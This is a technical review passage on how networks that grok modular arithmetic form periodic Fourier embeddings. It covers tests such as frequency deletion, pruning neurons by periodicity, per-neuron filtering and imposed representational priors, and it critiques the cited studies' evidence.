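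Training directly on addition gave mixed results. Models trained on numbers of up to nine digits handled three digits at a time, so each part of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry. These models developed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 and had near-perfect probe scores. When every number and answer fitted into one three-digit token, no sum wrapped around. The peaks then varied with the optimiser and the seed, and probe scores stayed near chance, although one of these runs grokked. As in the MNIST result, the network in that run generalised without the structure that a cyclic task would encourage.

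Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, compared embeddings with arithmetic errors in existing models. A probe built from sines and cosines could identify a number from its embedding almost perfectly in most of the models. The exception was the largest of the four OLMo 2 models in the table, which answer directly, without worked examples in the prompt.

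| OLMo 2 model, by number of weights | Wave pattern in number embeddings | Addition errors | Subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Yes | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| 7 billion | Yes | 1.12% | 0.36% |
| 13 billion | Yes | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| 32 billion | Barely | 0.05% | 0.37% |

In the table, the smallest model had the wave pattern and made the most addition errors, while the largest mostly lacked it and made the fewest. The pattern is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for adding small numbers accurately. It may still help, because the models differ greatly in size, which could hide its effect.

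Within a single model, numbers whose embeddings break the pattern may still cause some errors. In the one-billion-weight Llama 3, the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 was in the range that Kadlčík and colleagues used for addition, and it appeared in about 0.4% of the questions but 4.6% of the errors. In subtraction, the misread numbers appeared in 0.6% of the questions and only 0.4% of the errors. When the researchers adjusted the four embeddings to fit the pattern, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving those numbers, but only from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications.

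A model can correctly add numbers of a familiar length without having learned the general rule for addition. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) found that models with near-perfect addition on the lengths in their training data failed abruptly on longer numbers. Periodic number embeddings may make arithmetic easier to learn, but only a test on unseen problems directly measures a model's skill.

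### What to check when the two disagree

The table lists the most common mismatches, with a quick check for each. A symptom can have several causes, so the middle column gives only the most likely one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic weights, but validation accuracy near chance | The memorised part outweighs the rule | Build an idealised copy from the strongest frequencies and their phases, and test it on held-out pairs |
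| Weights look random just after memorisation | The phases may agree before the power concentrates | Compare the input and output phases of each neuron |
| Clear peaks, but consistently wrong answers | The network computes another rule, such as a − b or a + b + 1 | Compare its answers with those rules |
| Flat pooled spectrum, but high accuracy | Different neurons use different frequencies | Compute a separate spectrum for each neuron |
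| Flat spectrum in every neuron, but high accuracy | The residues are in the wrong order for the task | Use the basis that matches the operation |
| Peaks shrink long after generalisation | A few very large weights, possibly with a fall in accuracy | Measure validation accuracy again, and plot absolute power and the largest weights |
| No link between embedding concentration and accuracy at a small modulus | Random columns already look concentrated | Shuffle the rows for a baseline, or repeat at a larger modulus |
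| Activation entropy falls, but validation accuracy doesn't rise | The activations use fewer directions without forming waves | Look for waves in those directions |
| Peaks in a language model's number embeddings, but weak arithmetic | The peaks reflect how often numbers occur in text | Fit a probe for the last digit and test it on numbers left out of the fit |

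## Testing whether the network uses the frequencies it shows

A frequency can stand out in the embedding spectrum without affecting the network's answers. The next layer multiplies each embedding by a weight matrix, and if that matrix cancels a pattern, the rest of the network doesn't receive it, however much power it has. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, for example, the later layers made little use of the sixth frequency in the embedding.

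Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, gave their networks ready-made waves, a cosine and sine pair for each of several primes. For a modulus with no repeated prime factor, only the pairs for primes that divide it should matter, so a network adding modulo 15 would need the pairs for 3 and 5 but not the one for 7. Deleting a relevant pair lowered accuracy by 60 to 92 percentage points, while deleting an irrelevant one usually had no measurable effect. A spectrum of these embeddings would show relevant and irrelevant pairs equally clearly.

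A pattern can also accompany generalisation without causing it. Weight decay could concentrate the embedding on a few frequencies while also weakening the memorised part of the network. The spectrum and the accuracy would then improve together even if neither depended on the other. The table lists tests that address these doubts, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a positive result establishes |
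|---|---|
| Keep only chosen frequencies | The weights contain enough of the rule to give right answers |
| Remove chosen frequencies | The finished network depends on them |
| Remove neurons in order of periodicity | Generalisation depends more on the periodic neurons than on the others |
| Impose a structure during training | The structure affects whether or when the network generalises |
| Change only the embedding's spectrum during training | The embedding's own structure has this effect |

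### Removing or keeping frequencies

To remove frequency k from an embedding matrix, we subtract its wave from every column, using the Fourier coefficients C(k, j) and S(k, j):

E′(n, j) = E(n, j) − √(2/p) · [C(k, j) · cos(2πkn/p) + S(k, j) · sin(2πkn/p)]

The network is then tested on the held-out pairs with E′ in place of E. Removing a weak frequency is a poor control because it hardly changes the matrix. A fairer control adds a random pattern with the same total power as the deleted wave.

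Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies near the output, in the logits and in the signal that the hidden neurons send to the logits. Each key frequency takes up two directions in that signal, one for its cosine and one for its sine.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only their ten directions in the neurons' signal | 0.00000012 |
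| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. This is strong evidence that the finished network uses its key frequencies to compute its answers, but weaker evidence about the embedding, because later layers could build a periodic signal from inputs that are not clearly periodic.

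Rangamani also deleted frequencies from the earlier layers of the recurrent network by removing whole directions of each weight matrix. Outside the output matrix, these directions mixed several frequencies, so deleting one frequency weakened others too. Subtracting the wave itself avoids this problem in the embedding, but may still change how later layers process the remaining waves. For example, a ReLU neuron that loses its main input wave may switch on for different pairs and so pass on the other waves differently.

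A network's accuracy can stay high even after a frequency it uses is deleted. Rangamani's network stayed above 99% when any one of its six frequencies was deleted, because the other five still ranked the right answer first. The loss is more sensitive because it rises as soon as the right answer's lead shrinks. Recording both accuracy and loss therefore helps, as does deleting frequencies in groups as well as one at a time.

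During the plateau, removing the chosen frequencies has little measurable effect on held-out pairs, because accuracy on them is already near chance. Keeping only those frequencies, as the restricted loss does, is a more useful test at this stage. The effect of removal has to be measured on the training pairs, as in the excluded loss.

### Pruning neurons by periodicity

Doshi and colleagues introduced a test that removes whole neurons instead of frequencies. They applied it to the network they had trained without regularisation on about 4,700 pairs, half of all pairs at p = 97, with 35% of the labels randomised. The network had 500 squaring neurons, which formed two groups, one with a high inverse participation ratio (IPR) and one with a low IPR.

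They deleted neurons one at a time, in order of IPR, and tracked accuracy separately on each kind of pair.

| | Randomly labelled training pairs | Correctly labelled training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the lowest IPR first | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Delete the highest IPR first | Stays high | Falls | Falls |

The test is convincing because it was run in both directions. Deleting the periodic neurons made the network lose the rule, but it could still reproduce the wrong labels, which suggests that these neurons were not simply the most important ones for every kind of answer. In a second network, trained with moderate weight decay, deleting the periodic neurons even raised accuracy on the wrong labels, because the remaining neurons then had more influence on the output. Wang and colleagues found that concentrated neurons grow during training mainly in response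 to correctly labelled pairs, which also supports the view that different neurons handle the rule and the wrong labels.

In Gromov's solution, each neuron adds unwanted waves that cancel only approximately across the layer. Doshi and colleagues report that, with little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons not only memorise but also help cancel what remains of these waves. Deleting these neurons can therefore raise the loss on held-out pairs without changing accuracy. With strong weight decay, the periodic neurons cancel the remaining waves themselves through smaller secondary peaks in their spectra, so an IPR below 1 can be part of the solution rather than a remnant of memorisation.

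Another doubt is whether the pruning order reflects periodicity or just size. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, compared IPR with a measure that ignores periodicity, which they call neuron strength:

strength = max|w| · φ(max|u| + max|v|)

Here u and v are the neuron's weights for the two inputs, w its output weights and φ the activation function. The formula gives the largest contribution the neuron could make to any score. A ReLU neuron whose largest weights are 0.5 in u, 0.4 in v and 2 in w has a strength of 2 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 1.8.

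In ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 113, neuron strength and IPR were highly correlated, and pruning by either improved held-out accuracy by a similar amount. Deleting the most periodic neurons also deletes many of the strongest ones, so the IPR pruning test can't fully separate the effect of periodicity from that of strength. Comparing neurons of equal strength but different IPR would separate them.

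On modular multiplication, pruning by IPR brought no noticeable improvement, while pruning by strength brought a significant one. Networks trained on multiplication have periodic weights when the residues are in discrete-log order, so Liu and Lu's explanation, that multiplication lacks periodic patterns relevant to generalisation, is true only in the ordinary order. An IPR computed in discrete-log order would probably work much better. Strength has the practical advantage of not requiring a choice of order.

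### Filtering each neuron instead of deleting it

Liu and Lu also tried a filter that keeps every neuron. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in the output weights, kept that frequency in all three sets of weights and removed the other frequencies. Unlike Swaroop's idealised copies, the filtered network keeps the amplitudes that training produced.

The filter recovered near-perfect accuracy on held-out pairs even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, leaving only about 1,280 correct answers, a tenth of the full addition table. A network built from the discarded parts kept much of the memorised noise and had low accuracy on held-out pairs.

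At high noise levels, pruning helped much less than filtering, and filtering a pruned network worked less well than filtering the whole network. The rule is evidently spread over many neurons, including some that pruning would remove. This conflicts with Doshi and colleagues' description of separate subnetworks for the rule and the wrong labels, at least under heavy noise. The two teams used different activation functions, loss functions and noise levels, any of which could affect how cleanly the neurons separate into these subnetworks.

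Liu and Lu applied a cruder filter to a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output matrix. This raised held-out accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs from 100% to 36.8%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training pairs fell only to 98.1%.

These results show that the weights contain the rule, but not that the network uses it. When 80% of the labels were wrong, the unfiltered network's answers hardly reflected the rule. The filter also does not divide the network exactly, because a ReLU neuron's response to two signals together differs from the sum of its responses to each.

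### Imposing a structure during training

Tests on a finished network can't show whether the structure made accuracy rise. That requires an experiment that changes the structure during training and as little else as possible. The activation mixing in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* delayed grokking but did not target any particular structure.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, controlled the structure more directly. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs at p = 97. An extra term in the loss divided the training pairs into groups and rewarded the network for giving members of the same group similar hidden states:

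total loss = task loss + λ · grouping loss

For each pair i, the grouping loss is the average, over the other members q of its group, of

−ln [exp(zᵢ · z_q / 0.1) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / 0.1)]

Here z is the network's final hidden state for a pair, reduced to 64 numbers and scaled to length 1. The sum runs over every other training pair a. The term is small when pair i is more similar to its own group than to the rest.

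The main conditions differed only in how they grouped the pairs (a, b). The true grouping put pairs with the same sum together, such as (5, 4) and (6, 3). A second grouped pairs by their difference, a − b, which requires the same waves as addition but combines them differently. A third assigned pairs to groups at random, with the same group sizes as the true grouping.

| Condition | Runs that generalised within 50,000 steps | Median step |
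|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 19,950 |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 | 24,400 to 33,325, depending on λ |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | 25,200 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | – |
| Weight norm matched to the same-sum runs | 0 of 15 | – |

The last row is a control for weight size. The grouping loss made the weights two to three times larger in total, and weight size by itself affects how soon a network groks. Howe therefore trained networks without the grouping loss but rescaled their weights at every step to match the total size in a same-sum run. None generalised, and their scores grew so large that the networks gave wrong answers almost all the probability. Larger weights alone therefore don't explain why the same-sum runs succeeded. However, the control matches only the total size, and the grouping loss may have enlarged some layers more than others.

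The contrast between the random groups and the other two groupings is too large to be chance, even though runs at different strengths λ shared the same starting weights and so were not fully independent. The content of the imposed structure therefore matters. But this doesn't show that the true grouping is necessary or even helpful for generalising, since all ten ordinarily trained networks generalised and the difference grouping did at least as well as the true one.

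The random groups are also not a neutral control, because a network can satisfy them only by memorising which pair belongs to which group. The extra loss therefore rewards memorisation throughout training. At the highest λ, networks took 10,000 to 15,000 steps to learn even the training answers, compared with a few hundred normally. The 0 of 20 result shows that strongly rewarding the wrong structure can block generalisation, but not that a lack of structure causes the ordinary plateau.

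The evidence for a speed-up is weaker. At the highest λ, six of ten same-sum runs generalised sooner than the ordinary run from the same starting weights, the best at step 2,000 instead of 5,500. But two never generalised, and at the two lower values of λ the typical run was slower than its counterpart. These results do not justify Howe's conclusion that the time needed to form the right structure causes the delay.

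### What the probes showed in 95 runs

Howe also tracked two signs of structure. One was the share of the embedding's power in its eight strongest frequencies, a share that would be about 0.19 for random weights. The other was the cosine gap, which measures how much more similar hidden states are between held-out pairs with the same sum than between held-out pairs with different sums. According to the abstract, structure formation "precedes and predicts generalization in all 95 runs".

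The exact test, given in a footnote, is much looser. A run passed if its cosine gap exceeded 0.05 or its top-eight share exceeded 0.45 at some point before held-out accuracy reached 95%. Only 51 of the 95 runs generalised, and the other 44 passed automatically. Any of those 51 could pass on the cosine gap alone, without any change in its embedding spectrum. A run could also pass when accuracy had already risen most of the way to 95%. In the same-sum runs, the grouping loss directly trains the network to widen the gap, although only on the training pairs.

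The footnote's second claim is that no run exceeded a top-eight share of 0.8 without generalising. This is better evidence that a highly concentrated embedding goes with generalisation, but it doesn't show that the concentration comes first, because a network might pass 0.8 only as its accuracy rises. The lower threshold, 0.45, had exceptions. Howe mentions a stalled same-sum run that ended with a top-eight share of 0.54 and an accuracy of 28%. An alarm set at that threshold would have gone off, although the network had not generalised when training stopped.

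### Which structures help, and when

*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), a companion study, tested further groupings in the same kind of network. One grouped pairs when a and b each fell within the same band of ten numbers, such as 20 to 29. A network can learn these bands without memorising individual pairs, but only 1 of 15 runs generalised, about the same as with random groups. Howe concludes that a grouping allows generalisation only if it can be built from the features the final solution uses.

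The result rules out learnability as the explanation for the difference between groupings. Bands and waves are less distinct than Howe suggests, because any pattern over the residues is a sum of waves. A wave of frequency 1 places neighbouring numbers close together, and higher frequencies sharpen the edges of the bands. Bands therefore require a particular set of many frequencies, while any few frequencies can represent either sums or differences.

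The most reliable grouping matched each pair only with its mirror image, such as (3, 8) with (8, 3), and didn't use the answers. Only 31% of the training pairs had a mirror image in the training set, but all 15 runs generalised, typically 2.7 times sooner than without the grouping. Mirror images have the same sum and the same product, so this grouping gives no information about which of the two operations to learn.

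Applying the same-sum grouping only for the first 2,000 steps worked better than applying it throughout:

| Steps with the same-sum grouping | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 8 of 10 | 1.25 times |
| 0 to 2,000 | 10 of 10 | 2.7 times |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 times |

An early push apparently has a lasting effect. Stopping early also limits weight growth, which probably explains part of the improvement over the whole run. The two short windows are more comparable, and the gap between them is modest given ten runs each.

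In the first paper's most impressive speed-up, networks generalised 8.6 times sooner with the total weight norm fixed at 45 and the same-sum grouping. The companion study also found that networks with the same fixed norm and no grouping were just as fast, so the speed-up came from the norm. The grouping did make the exact norm matter less. Each increase of 10 in the norm multiplied the time to generalise by at least 31 without the grouping, but by only 1.22 with it.

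Faster generalisation is therefore not good evidence that an intervention supplied the missing structure. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) likewise reports that limiting the geometry of a transformer's hidden states made it learn modular addition faster, even though the limits contained no information about which pairs have the same answer.

### Changing the embedding itself

Howe's grouping loss acts on the final hidden state, several layers after the embedding, so it can change the embedding only through gradients passed back through those layers. The embedding's power concentrated earlier with the same-sum grouping than in any other condition, so the intervention changed both the spectrum and the outcome. This could be because a periodic embedding helps the network generalise, or because the generalisation comes from better later layers and the embedding adapts to them.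 Blocking the grouping loss from changing the embedding, while leaving everything else the same, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Furuta and colleagues used a more direct test. They transplanted a finished embedding into a new network and froze it, so the network couldn't alter it. But the embedding's size and small number of independent directions could also affect the result. Shuffling the embedding's rows preserves both but removes the waves, so comparing a shuffled copy with the original would isolate the effect of the waves.

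Dalal and colleagues come closest to changing the spectrum alone. They penalise the sum of the Fourier coefficients' absolute values, which is called an ℓ1 penalty. Ordinary weight decay shrinks each coefficient in proportion to its size, so small ones fade slowly. An ℓ1 penalty shrinks every coefficient by the same amount, so the small ones reach zero and a few large ones remain. Networks trained this way learned modular arithmetic up to three times faster and bypassed grokking.

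This is the best evidence so far that concentrating the spectrum can itself make generalisation happen earlier. But the penalty also shrinks the weights overall, which can speed up grokking by itself. An equally strong penalty computed with the residues in a random order would shrink the weights without favouring the right waves. If that penalty didn't speed up grokking, the original speed-up would be due to the frequencies rather than the smaller weights.

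The penalty can also make deletion tests cleaner in networks that learn both addition and multiplication. In these networks, the two operations' spectra share embedding dimensions, so trying to remove one operation's waves also damages the other's. Applying the penalty to groups of dimensions separated the two spectra.
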